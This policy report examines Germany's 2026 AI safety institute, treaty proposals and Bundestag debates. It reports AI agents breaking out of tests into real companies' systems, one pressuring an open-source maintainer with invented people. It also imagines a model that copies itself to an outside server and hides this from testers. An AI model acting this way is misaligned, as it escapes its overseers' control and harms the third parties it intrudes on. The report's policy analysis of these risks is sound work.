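Officials who agree to an institute have to find perhaps 60 million euros a year and people who can test models, but they don't need an opinion on superintelligence or the consent of any foreign government. If they agree to the treaty, they have to argue in Brussels and New York that the most capable AI may be impossible to control. They then have to win over Washington, where Donald Trump declared in September 2026 that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Berliner Zeitung.

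The treaty would also bind Germany. The retail group Schwarz is building a data centre for 100,000 AI chips in Lübbenau, and inspectors would probably want to know what its customers train there. The German government wants more such centres, yet it would be negotiating limits on their use. It would have some leverage, because the machines that make the most advanced chips depend on mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf. But threatening to withhold these parts from an ally would be a drastic step and would cost both companies a lot of business.

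If loss of control is not a real prospect, a long pause could needlessly delay new medicines and other useful things, while an institute would waste little and might still help against cyberattacks. If it is a real prospect, an institute that only advises could describe the danger accurately without being able to stop it, and ministers could cite the institute when asked to do more. The main risk of a treaty in that case is cheating, because states that complied would fall behind those that did not, and the danger would remain.

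The government decided on an institute in June 2026, and in November PauseAI was still asking it to take up the treaty. But KIRA had made the easier request, and Claude Mythos arrived at a convenient moment. PauseAI also had almost no money and had registered as a lobbyist only in January, so the outcome does not show that quiet advice works better than campaigning. In Britain, more than 100 parliamentarians support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, according to the summit petition, so some elected politicians are willing to go further than setting up an institute.

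Officials do not have to choose between the two, because Germany would need its own experts to check the thresholds and tests in PauseAI's treaty. Public talk of extinction may help the institute by making it look moderate, or it may make the whole subject look eccentric to a cautious ministry. There is no good evidence from Germany for either effect.

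## The German AI Safety and Security Institute

Several groups had drawn up plans for a German institute by the spring of 2026, and KIRA had sent its plan to the ministries a year earlier. The government acted only after an American company built a tool that German officials feared and could not examine.

### Claude Mythos and the banks

Anthropic's Claude Mythos found security holes in a range of programs, and some of the holes had gone unnoticed for decades. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*, a dpa report on the June decision, the German government at first had no access to the model, and BSI would say only that it was in contact with Anthropic. The few companies with early access could find and repair holes in their own software, while everyone else risked an attacker getting a similar model first.

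Tech Policy Press traces the wider German interest in an institute to a public debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system. Banks are an obvious worry because many still run very old programs and a failure at one can delay payments at others. But neither the dpa report nor Bitkom's position paper, which cites Mythos as proof that Germany is unprepared, mentions banks, so the financial system was probably one of several examples of what could go wrong.

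*Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter of 7 May from the AI industry to the government and the Bundestag, described AI models as an offensive cyber weapon and "no longer a future scenario". It cited tests by the British AI Security Institute, which had found that specialised models, including Mythos, could for the first time carry out complex attacks on company networks by themselves. One attack that Mythos completed had 32 steps. The signatories of the 2023 warnings had asked officials to trust a forecast, but the letter could cite a friendly government's test results on a danger for which BSI was already responsible.

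On 8 June the National Security Council decided to found the institute. The coalition had created the Council, chaired by the chancellor, the year before to respond quickly to crises of every kind. At the same meeting the Council also discussed the Middle East and ordered a review of the laws on supplying the population and the armed forces in an emergency. Ministers were therefore treating advanced AI as a national security issue, whereas the 2018 strategy had treated AI mostly as industrial policy. Wildberger promised that world-class experts would test new models such as Mythos quickly, and he cited the British institute as an example.

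A week later, the dependence on American decisions became even clearer when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's models for finding software vulnerabilities. When journalists asked the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt (CSU), about the block, he said it was good to be able to help shape new technology, because otherwise "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims", according to dpa's *Minister* (2026). The block came too late to have caused the June decision. An institute also does not solve the problem of access, since it cannot test a model that a foreign government has made unavailable.

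### Whether anyone named loss of control

As reported by the press and legal scholars, none of the official statements on the institute mentions extinction. Those from June seem not to mention loss of control either. The stated goal was to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. But dpa reported that the institute would look at "safety" as well as "security". Its example of a safety failure was a system that suggests a horror film to someone who has asked for a children's film.

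By the end of August the description of the institute had become more serious. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), a notice on the business website why.berlin, gives the institute's subjects as cyber risks and, increasingly, loss of control. The notice is a second-hand summary of federal information, and dpa's account of the same announcement does not use the term "loss of control". If the summary is right, loss of control entered the official description within twelve weeks of the June decision. The most likely reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI had to admit in July that models being tested had broken into the computers of real companies.

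Officials could call a model's escape a loss of control without accepting the rest of the argument for existential risk. The companies did eventually stop their models in July, so an official may well think of such an escape as an accident that engineers can prevent next time. The people who signed the warnings fear a system that would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

### Two authorities and one German word

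The institute's official name is AISI Deutschland. It started in Berlin without a ceremony or photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* of 31 August. A BMDS spokesperson had said early that month that its core was at work. For now it is a "virtual" institution, which means it has no legal form of its own and uses people and equipment at BSI and BNetzA. BMDS and the interior ministry share responsibility for it.

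German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both security and safety, but the government has used the English distinction to divide the work. BSI is responsible for security, meaning the protection of an AI system and its data against attack and misuse. BNetzA is responsible for safety, which covers unintended errors. dpa-AFX gives the examples of a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late and a medical AI overlooking a tumour on an X-ray.

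Loss of control does not fit well into either half. When the OpenAI model broke out of its test, nobody had attacked or misused it. It had not failed at its task, as the medical AI does, but was too good at it. The incident was a security problem for the company whose computers the model entered and a safety problem for OpenAI. dpa-AFX cites the break-ins to show that the line between safety and security is not always clear. Two authorities can cooperate on such a case, but someone has to decide which one leads, and loss of control, the danger the warnings are about, is the most likely to raise that question.

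BSI had some experience with AI, whereas BNetzA is better known for regulating electricity, telecommunications and railways. *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025) describes BSI's office on the campus in Saarbrücken, which has existed since 2021 and had about 30 staff in late 2025. One of its two AI units works on the security of AI systems, and the other develops methods of assessing them and supports consumer protection.

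The institute is to assess the opportunities and risks of AI models for Germany, make the country more resilient, advise the federal government and work towards common standards with foreign partners. Pralle and colleagues add that it is to share security findings with business and civil society. Exchanges with the French and British institutes and with the EU's AI Office have begun. Dobrindt said that the institute gives Germany a basis for catching up internationally in AI. This is an odd expectation for a body that tests models built by others, and it shows how strongly the old worry about falling behind persists even in discussions of AI safety.

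The government chose Berlin as the institute's site for the first phase only. Saarland had campaigned hardest to host it, and its premier, Anke Rehlinger, had offered to cover the rent for a time. Bavaria wanted it in Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag argued for Dresden and Darmstadt. The government preferred a site close to the ministries, which makes sense because the institute's advisers may have to discuss classified findings at short notice. Saarland's economics minister has said the state will try again for the second phase.

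### What the government had decided by October

In that second phase, the institute is to cover more subjects and have more capacity. The government has not said when the phase will begin or how large the institute will be. In July it told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal form. Its October answer, printed as Bundestag paper 21/8727, gave little more detail. According to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, and intended to build it up step by step.

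The institute still had no head in late September, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*. By late October, BSI had not run its own tests on Mythos, the model that had prompted the decision more than four months earlier, though it had examined the July attack by the OpenAI model. BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, which summarises two government answers. The same answers mention up to 250 million euros for secure AI, but that money is for a framework contract for AI platforms, not for the institute. The government does not plan a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI.

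When the Council made its decision, Bitkom said that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France. This was premature, since by Bitkom's own account the British institute had hired a team of leading researchers in its first eleven weeks. Germany's pace is defensible, because a badly designed institute would be hard to fix and the core of the German one is already working. But in that time developers released several new generations of models, and Germany depended on whatever its partners chose to share about them.

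### The quarrel over the remit

Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) proposes that the institute study only frontier models and the risks they pose to Germany's national security and sovereignty. Bitkom names four dangers: offensive cyber capabilities, misuse to develop weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and mass manipulation. These are nearly the same four that developers are meant to assess under the EU code of practice. The institute would stay out of labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics, because other bodies are responsible for them. Although Bitkom is an industry association, it would also keep the institute away from competitiveness and the expansion of data centres.

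Researchers at DFKI want the institute to have a much wider remit. According to Tech Policy Press, it would extend to privacy, ethics and human oversight, and to the use of AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement. If a faulty system wrongly refused someone a benefit, the case would fall within this remit but outside the one Bitkom proposes.

The dispute over present and future harms has become a dispute over staffing. Anyone who believes that talk of future risks distracts from present harms will see Bitkom's list as confirmation, with a state institute devoted to disasters that have mostly not happened while people suffer from systems already in use. Bitkom can reply that Germany has data protection authorities and labour courts, but until 2026 had nobody whose job was to find out what a frontier model can do.

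Bitkom is right about this gap, but few of the existing bodies can test a model. A labour court checking whether a recruitment system disadvantages women needs much the same kind of engineers as a ministry checking whether a model can hack into a power station. An institute could lend its engineers to such bodies without taking over their responsibilities or taking positions on labour law. That would be close to the "roof with interfaces" that Kevin Baum of DFKI has described.

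A wide remit also poses a practical risk. Present harms produce complaints every week from identifiable people who can turn to their members of parliament, whereas loss of control on the scale the warnings describe would produce none until it was too late for complaints to help. In an office that had to deal with both, the weekly cases would probably crowd out research on loss of control, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. Reserving a share of the budget for each would help.

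Both proposals suit their proponents. Very few of Bitkom's 2,300 members build frontier models, so nearly all of them would fall outside a narrow institute's remit. DFKI does research on much of the longer list and would have plenty to contribute. Still, the debate has changed since 2023. Kersting now wants a safety institute, and Bitkom counts loss of control among the risks to national security.

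The government has not decided exactly what the institute will do. Thomas Jarzombek (CDU), parliamentary state secretary in the digital ministry, has indicated that it will cover more subjects over time, which could mean biological weapons or discrimination. In September he said that the institute should be a team that can also help and fend off attacks, rather than a traditional government agency. Bitkom's paper expressly excludes such operational defence, because the institute is supposed to recognise dangers early. A team that responded to every serious cyberattack would have little time to study new models.

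### Money, pay and the case for a GmbH

The proposed budgets of 60 to 75 million euros a year are modelled on the British institute's 66 million pounds, which Bitkom converts to just over 76 million euros. The table compares Britain's arrangements with Bitkom's proposal and the situation in Germany in October 2026.

| | British institute | Bitkom's proposal | DE-AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | about 76 million euros a year | at least 100 million euros over two years, then at least 75 million a year | undecided in the long term |
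| Staff | more than 250 | no number given | undecided in the long term |
| Legal form | part of a ministry | company owned by the federal government | undecided |
| Pay | better than in the rest of the civil service | exemption from federal pay limits | undecided |
| Power to give companies orders | none | none | none |

The British figures work out at about 300,000 euros per employee, including computers and all other costs. At that rate, 60 million euros would pay for about 200 people. Bitkom wants the government to release the money in stages, as the institute succeeds in hiring people of international standing. This protects taxpayers from funding an expensive institute without experts, but it could also deter experts, who may not want to leave a good job for an institute whose budget depends on whether others join. Bitkom proposes to solve this by first hiring a technical director with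 a worldwide reputation, who would then attract the others.

Pay is the most awkward obstacle. Germany's budgetary ban on preferential treatment (*Besserstellungsverbot*) prevents bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report that pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment has risen by 45 per cent since 2023. A researcher who could work at a San Francisco laboratory would need a strong sense of mission to accept a German public-sector salary instead.

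They therefore recommend a GmbH modelled on the innovation agency SPRIND, as KIRA had done in 2025. Because SPRIND is a company under private law, public-sector collective agreements do not bind it as they would a public authority. Its own 2023 statute also lets it decide for itself to pay someone more than the ban allows, if there are compelling reasons, and carry over 30 per cent of its yearly federal allocation. An institute with the same freedom and a budget of 60 million euros could carry over 18 million. It could then use computing money saved in the autumn when an important model came out in January, instead of having to spend it by the end of December.

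A GmbH would have these freedoms only if the Bundestag granted them by law, as it did for SPRIND. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a law could give an ordinary public body the same freedoms. Bitkom wants the Bundestag to grant the pay exemption and, later, access to classified documents.

The legal form also affects who controls the findings. As sole shareholder, the government would appoint the director and could issue instructions and demand any information. Pralle and colleagues think this keeps the company democratically accountable, but a minister could use the same power to stop an embarrassing test. Tech Policy Press notes that the Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025 and gave more weight to innovation and competitiveness, and it recommends stable funding and a right to publish inconvenient results. The articles of association could guarantee that right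 despite the shareholder's other powers.

### Getting to see unreleased models

The institute can warn the government about a model only if it has access before the release, and it has to rely on developers to grant that access. Bitkom expects them to do so if the institute is good enough, because they benefit from competent testers. In OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry of 5 August in the lobby register, the company declared that it was lobbying for a German institute and contributing its experience from abroad. This is weak evidence for Bitkom's view, because OpenAI has little to lose as long as the institute cannot order it to do anything.

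The present structure could weaken this willingness. A developer who shows a model to DE-AISI is also showing it to BNetzA and BSI, which both have enforcement powers. BNetzA could, for example, ask the European Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models, based on something the developer had revealed in confidence. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute give the two authorities only general findings that do not identify a developer. That may be hard while its staff come from those authorities. BSI has stressed that the institute will not regulate or supervise markets, which should reassure developers somewhat.

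### If the institute finds a dangerous model

Suppose an American company gives DE-AISI a new model three weeks before release. In a test, the model steals a password, copies itself to an outside server, and hides the copy from the testers.

The institute first has to make sure that the test does no harm. In July 2026, agents that the British institute was testing acted on the live internet without permission. One of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The British testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and were not actively watching it. They found out, published what had happened and changed their methods. A new German team with less experience could easily make the same mistake, and in this example the copy on the outside server would already be a problem.

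The institute would then tell the developer, who might fix the model or delay the release, but the institute could not require either. If the developer released the model anyway, it could even say in its documentation that the German government had tested the model, without revealing the result.

Next, the institute would inform the government. Under Bitkom's plan, its reports would go to the digital, interior and defence ministries, the Chancellery and the National Security Council. The chancellor could telephone the company or the US government. Partner institutes could repeat the test, which would make the finding harder to dismiss, but none of these steps would oblige the company to act.

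German authorities have some powers of their own. BSI can warn the public about an insecure product, as it did in 2022 with the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky. BNetzA can turn to the European Commission, which can demand that a provider reduce a serious risk and can take a model off the European market. But this model is not on the market yet, and the Commission could not withdraw it if the company kept it for its own use in an American data centre.

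If the institute passes the finding to BNetzA, the next developer may refuse to give it any access. If it keeps the finding confidential, as Pralle and colleagues recommend for information about particular developers, it protects its access but leaves the only regulator with real power uninformed. The separation between institute and regulator would then do the most harm in the kind of case for which the state wanted an institute. The institute could agree with developers in advance on a short list of findings that it must always report, such as a model that copies itself and conceals having done so. Some companies might then stay away, but their refusal would also give the government useful information.

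The outcome would be better if the institute had instead found a model that could detect vulnerabilities in German banks' software but otherwise followed instructions. BSI could alert the banks, which could fix the vulnerabilities before the release without the developer's consent. An adviser without powers is quite useful against this kind of danger. But if a model escapes its developer's control, there is no vulnerability in Germany to fix, and only the developer or its government can stop the model in time. DE-AISI's design therefore suits hacking, the danger that led to its founding, much better than it suits loss of control.

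Claudia Plattner, the president of BSI, which is helping to build the institute, called its founding a milestone. In October, after further incidents, she complained to Der Spiegel that all the large providers in the United States and China took security far too lightly. Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* reports that she wants rules that go beyond voluntary commitments, and a body that checks whether companies obey them. The institute will not be allowed to carry out such checks.

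## What government and parliament said in autumn 2026

A few weeks before Plattner's complaint, Chancellor Friedrich Merz had signed an international declaration with much the same demand, that someone check the AI companies. The declaration followed a new round of extinction warnings in September 2026, some from people who had worked on AI systems. Bachran, in *Lobo über KI-Sorgen*, quotes Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, as saying that the people building AI seriously believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing trick.

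### The first replies

In mid-September the federal government said it took the warnings very seriously, Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported. A spokesperson favoured solutions among the G7 group of large industrial democracies. The digital ministry referred to the new German institute, whose job is to recognise security risks early.

The phrase "take seriously" is weak evidence of what anyone in the government believed, since police take a bomb threat seriously even when they are nearly sure it is a hoax. No official went as far as Hagendorff, who told the same broadcaster that the danger of extinction was real. But officials in 2026 went straight to the question of what to do, whereas in 2023 Brake had told the digital committee that some of the risks might lie much further in the future.

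Their two remedies, a G7 agreement and the institute, were weak. A G7 agreement would cover the American laboratories but not the Chinese ones, and it would need the consent of Donald Trump, who that same week dismissed the safety concerns as a "conspiracy" and said that the United States wanted to keep its lead over China. The G7's earlier code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, from October 2023, is voluntary. The institute was two weeks old, had no head and could not give companies orders.

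Wildberger sounded more alarmed about an OpenAI agent that had got into a government statistics portal connected with the Australian health system. He told the BBC that this was "very worrying", according to dpa-AFX. On the plane to Delhi in February, his example of a danger had been people who rely on AI too much, but by September he was worried about an AI system that had gone where it was not supposed to go.

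### The declaration for binding rules

Merz and 17 other heads of state or government declared that AI must remain "unter menschlicher Leitung, Aufsicht und Kontrolle" (under human leadership, supervision and control). Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported on 22 September that the signatories want to require companies to test their systems, submit to independent checks and keep transparent safety protocols. The United States and China had not signed.

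This was a considerable change for Germany. In November 2023 it had proposed with France and Italy that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Now the chancellor wanted to impose duties on them. These would add little in Germany, because the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them. The independent checks go further than the Act, which lets developers do the testing themselves.

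The words about human control are harder to interpret. They could mean that governments must prevent people from losing control of AI, which would accept one step of the argument for existential risk, at least as a possibility. But German officials have long used "control" in a legal sense, to mean that a person can review and overturn a machine's decision. A head of government thinking of benefit claims could have signed the same sentence. The demand for safety tests points towards the first reading, though someone who feared only hackers might also want such tests.

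The declaration's main weakness is that the United States and China did not sign it. According to figures Brandl gave in 2023, those two countries produce 88 per cent of large AI models. Signatories in the EU can impose obligations on American companies that want to sell there, but this gives them little control over a model that a company keeps for its own use.

A United Nations expert panel also called for stricter rules in September, modelled on those for aviation and nuclear power stations. An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an authority has certified it. Merz and the others wanted independent checks, but apparently did not say that a company must wait for the result.

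### The Bundestag on 25 September

The Greens asked for a topical debate (*Aktuelle Stunde*), a series of short speeches without a vote. In dpa-AFX's *Grüne sehen große Defizite bei KI-Regulierung in Deutschland* (2026), Irene Mihalic, one of the group's parliamentary managers, said the reasons were urgent warnings from IT specialists and scientists and serious incidents with AI agents that several companies had reported. She thought companies in a race worth billions were not living up to their responsibility, and she wanted the government to present an "AI protection plan" soon. Her group mainly wanted to know whether the state was doing enough to protect people.

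German constitutional law bears on that question. The Federal Constitutional Court derives a duty to protect life from the Basic Law. In a 1978 case about a new type of nuclear reactor at Kalkar, it held that the state must take precautions even against unlikely disasters, but that citizens must accept the risk that remains once a disaster can be ruled out by practical reason. Mihalic may not have had the case in mind, but it fits the dispute about AI rather well. The state would clearly have to act if the risk were 10 to 20 per cent, as Hinton estimates, but it is much less obvious that it must act now if Kersting is right that AGI will not come in his lifetime.

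Speakers from several parliamentary groups thanked the Greens for the debate, Rhein-Zeitung reported. According to dpa-AFX, Franziska Brantner, the Greens' co-leader, pointed out that models had already broken out of test environments and entered other people's systems. She therefore wanted supervisors who could face the companies as equals, as well as rules on liability. Her argument about loss of control does not depend on a forecast, but it does not establish everything in the warnings, because the companies did eventually stop their models.

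Karl Lauterbach (SPD), a former health minister, came closest to the reasoning behind the warnings. He demanded a slowdown in the development of new models, arguing that in two years at the latest AI would do most of the work of developing AI. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by laboratory employees, had given much the same reason in July. In spring 2023 Spies had found no German politician calling for a moratorium. Lauterbach's demand was milder but related, and it came from a well-known member of a governing party.

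In the same speech Lauterbach said that Germany had to catch up in AI or face "a brutal dependence". The two demands are compatible, since it is easier to catch up with a competitor who has slowed down. But for that reason, an official in Washington might doubt that safety was his motive. Lauterbach would be more convincing if he wanted the same limits to apply to Germany's own plans.

Tobias Ebenberger (AfD) said that nobody could want an artificial superintelligence that had taken on a life of its own. Almost everybody can agree with this, as von Wendt had hoped when he proposed the term "uncontrollable AI", and it doesn't commit the speaker to any particular policy. The AfD group's written questions that autumn were about hacking. The Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) describes a question about how quickly Mythos finds flaws in existing software.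 The Bundestag's *Veränderte Rahmenbedingungen für Cyberangriffe thematisiert* (2026) describes another about AI models that attackers use against federal institutions.

Government and opposition agreed most about dependence. Brantner said that whoever lacks the technology remains dependent. Jarzombek, speaking for the digital ministry, wanted more focus on making AI companies easier to found, though he also called for global safety standards. Worrying about dependence is reasonable after the American block on Anthropic's models in June. But founding German AI companies does not address loss of control, since a German company could lose control of its model too.

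Sonja Lemke (Linke) insisted that AI companies pay the authors whose works they use for training. None of the five speakers quoted in the press mentioned extinction or called the warnings exaggerated, but a topical debate usually has more than ten speakers, so others may have done so. The journalist Sascha Lobo rejected the fears most bluntly, calling them sheer scaremongering on television. Bachran reports that he argued American technology bosses wanted rules that their Chinese competitors could never meet.

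Members of parliament had good reasons to be more careful than Lobo. In September 2026, they risked looking foolish after the next incident if they called the danger imaginary, and eccentric right away if they predicted the end of humanity. Talking about break-outs and dependence avoided both risks. This may explain why their speeches were so much milder than the warnings they were answering, though it is a guess about their motives.

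### Wildberger's "greatest risk"

The federal government held its digital summit in Berlin on 2 and 3 November, with more than 1,000 guests. Wildberger opened it by saying that he took the risks of AI seriously, but that the greatest risk was moving too slowly and making no decisions. Germany would then become even more dependent and miss opportunities for growth, he said, according to Deutschlandfunk (2026).

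If Wildberger meant this literally, he can hardly take the extinction warnings very seriously. Germany has about 84 million inhabitants, so a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone means 840,000 expected deaths in Germany alone. Hardly anyone would consider slower growth a greater risk than that. Wildberger may think the probability is far lower than 1 per cent. Or he may have meant the greatest risk that Germany can do something about, which is easier to defend, because a German minister has much more influence over German growth than over a laboratory in San Francisco. But that reading is hard to square with the declaration the chancellor had signed six weeks earlier to influence such laboratories.

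Slowness is also a problem for safety. If making no decisions is the greatest risk, deciding on the institute's long-term budget and staff would be a good place to start.

Merz told the summit that safety and trust were a considerable advantage for Germany as a business location, and that the government had created the institute for this reason. In June the reason had been German officials' fear of an American model. Christoph Neuberger, the director of the Weizenbaum Institute, where Rehak works, similarly told Deutschlandfunk that a balanced legal framework could become an advantage for Europe and that other countries could take the AI Act as a model. Merz was less favourable to regulation and said that bureaucracy must not be an obstacle.

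The argument works for products whose safety matters to the buyer. A hospital will pay more for software that overlooks fewer tumours. But if a developer spends an extra year ensuring its model cannot escape, everyone benefits, while the customer gets the same model a year later. Nobody gains a commercial advantage from this kind of safety unless the law requires it of competitors too. Merz's September declaration would help with that, whereas an appeal to the market would not.

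### Lighter rules and more computers

At the summit Merz also called computing power the currency of AI and promised to quadruple Germany's computing capacity by 2030. The government supports the EU's "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law, because it wants to reduce the burden on small and medium-sized companies. The part on AI came into force in July. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

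The government's demands for binding rules in September and lighter ones in November are less contradictory than they seem. The postponed duties concern particular uses of AI, while the declaration was about companies whose systems might escape human control. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Germany now supports strict duties for developers and more lenient ones for many of the businesses that use their models, which is nearly the reverse of the position it took with France and Italy in 2023.

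Merz did not present the change as a reversal. He said that trust in the technology and freedom to innovate were both good for German industry, and Wildberger added that Europe needed successful AI companies of its own. Relief for small companies is a minor concern for people who mainly fear loss of control over AI, but those who fear unfair hiring software must wait sixteen months longer for protection.

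More computing capacity is harder to judge, because the same chips can run a factory's software, test a dangerous model or train one. Merz wants to promote research on AI models to reduce dependence, and has said he wants European frontier models. If Germany or its neighbours build them, the declaration's demands would apply to their own laboratories. The government could make its position more credible by saying now which tests a publicly funded model must pass before anyone may continue training it.

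The government was doing more against hacking. It had brought a cybersecurity bill before the Bundestag in June, and experts gave their views at a hearing in October. According to the Bundestag's *Lob und Kritik zum Cyberabwehr-Gesetzentwurf* (2026), Dobrindt said the law would move the state from reconnaissance to defence and let it "disrupt and destroy" attackers' infrastructure. Under the bill, the federal police forces could also delete or change stolen data. Daniel Baldy (SPD) described the attackers as private, semi-state or state actors. An AI agent that escapes from a test fits none of these descriptions very well. If it were running in an American data centre, German police could hardly destroy the computers, so they would have to ask the company to switch it off.

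### The Greens' motion on AI safety

The Greens had also put the economy first a few months earlier. In the summer, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen's motion *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* called for AI to contribute to competitiveness, good jobs and Europe's digital sovereignty. Their motion 21/8810, which the Bundestag first debated on 13 November, is about safety. AI & Data Summit's programme entry *Panel* (2026) lists Rebecca Lenhard, who co-wrote motion 21/8810, for a September discussion of AGI with KIRA's Privitera and Ralph Brinkhaus, the CDU/CSU's digital policy spokesman. Lenhard was evidently willing to treat AGI as a subject for politicians, but this doesn't show that KIRA influenced the motion.

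The motion drew attention because of a more ordinary problem, a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses. A week before the motion became public, operators had taken many websites offline as a precaution against the flaw. Lenhard said that AI would help attackers find such flaws ever faster, according to the news agency report *Nach PHP-Sicherheitslücke*. Her colleague Konstantin von Notz wanted the government to act on its lofty announcements.

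The motion goes well beyond such attacks. According to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026), the Greens want the government to:

- create binding safety requirements for autonomous AI and for AI that develops itself or other AI systems further;
- examine how to interrupt such systems in an emergency and shut them down safely;
- make sure that someone investigates serious incidents and that the public learns about them;
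- hold providers and their executives liable;
- turn DE-AISI into a capable, independent testing body and give BSI more staff, money and equipment;
- help authorities, companies and operators of critical infrastructure prepare for emergencies.

The first demand addresses the same worry as Lauterbach's speech, that AI will soon do the research on AI. It would need a threshold. Otherwise the strictest rules could apply to a student's project, because programmers everywhere use AI to write code and some of that code goes into other AI systems. It would also have to be implemented mainly through European law, because the AI Act leaves member states little room for their own requirements and almost all the laboratories concerned are abroad. The Greens do want the government to press for common standards in the EU and the United Nations.

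On shutdown, they ask only for an examination. That is sensible, because the problem has two parts and nobody has fully solved either. The first is being able to stop the system at all. A company can cut the power to a model on its own computers, but this no longer helps once the model has copied itself elsewhere, which the people who warn of existential risk expect a capable system to try. The second is shutting the system down "safely", because suddenly switching off an AI system that a hospital or an electricity grid depends on could hurt people. Operators would therefore need a way to work without it, which they can prepare whatever they think about superintelligence.

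Liability works best for incidents that people survive. An executive who must pay personally when a model breaks into somebody's computers has a reason to stop after the first small escape. The money would be hard to collect, because a German court cannot simply seize a chief executive's property in California.

The motion's most useful proposal may be investigating incidents. Developers of the most capable models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but they don't have to tell the public. Air travel became safer partly because investigators publish what went wrong, so other airlines can avoid the same mistake. AI companies have published some of their own failures, but under the motion outsiders would no longer depend on the companies' willingness to do so.

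Judging by the Bundestag's summary, which does not mention extinction, the Greens ask for neither a pause nor a ban on superintelligence. But their demands on self-improving systems and emergency shutdown address the control step more directly than anything the government had proposed. The Bundestag referred the motion to its committees, with the digital committee in charge. The motion has little chance of passing as it stands, because governing parties in Germany almost always vote against opposition motions, and Lauterbach's SPD governs with the CDU/CSU. The government could still adopt parts of it, most easily the study of emergency shutdown, because that would cost little and would not need US consent.

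## Do extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms?

Gasser, Kersting and AlgorithmWatch all made some version of the distraction claim without measuring whether attention had moved. But it is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it. If it is true, we should expect at least one of the following:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination, surveillance or lost jobs.
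- The media report less on these harms.
- Governments spend less on them or pass weaker laws against them.

Extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms only if those harms lose attention because of the warnings. Showing that extinction got a lot of attention does not establish this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises the problem of causation about the related claim that the warnings increased investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about existential risk.

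### What people worry about after reading about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how extinction warnings affect people's worries. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

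Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

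The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
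|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
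| Impact if they occur | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is statistically significant. The negative estimate, from May, is what the critics would expect. People who had read about extinction thought that present harms would have a smaller impact, perhaps because biased hiring software seems minor compared with the end of humanity. This result narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. But nobody in Britain took part in June, so the effect could still be real there.

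The p-values from the June experiment imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales is unlikely. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from it that the claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

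Participants read five headlines once, while the public has been hearing such warnings for more than three years. They also rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose which to address. The first two experiments included rankings, which are closer to such a choice, but the article focuses on the separate ratings.

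Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with Germans, so applying the result to Germany requires an assumption. The assumption seems reasonable, since there is no obvious reason why worrying about one danger would reduce concern about another among Germans but not among Americans. Still, Germans have read different newspapers and heard different experts, so they might respond differently.

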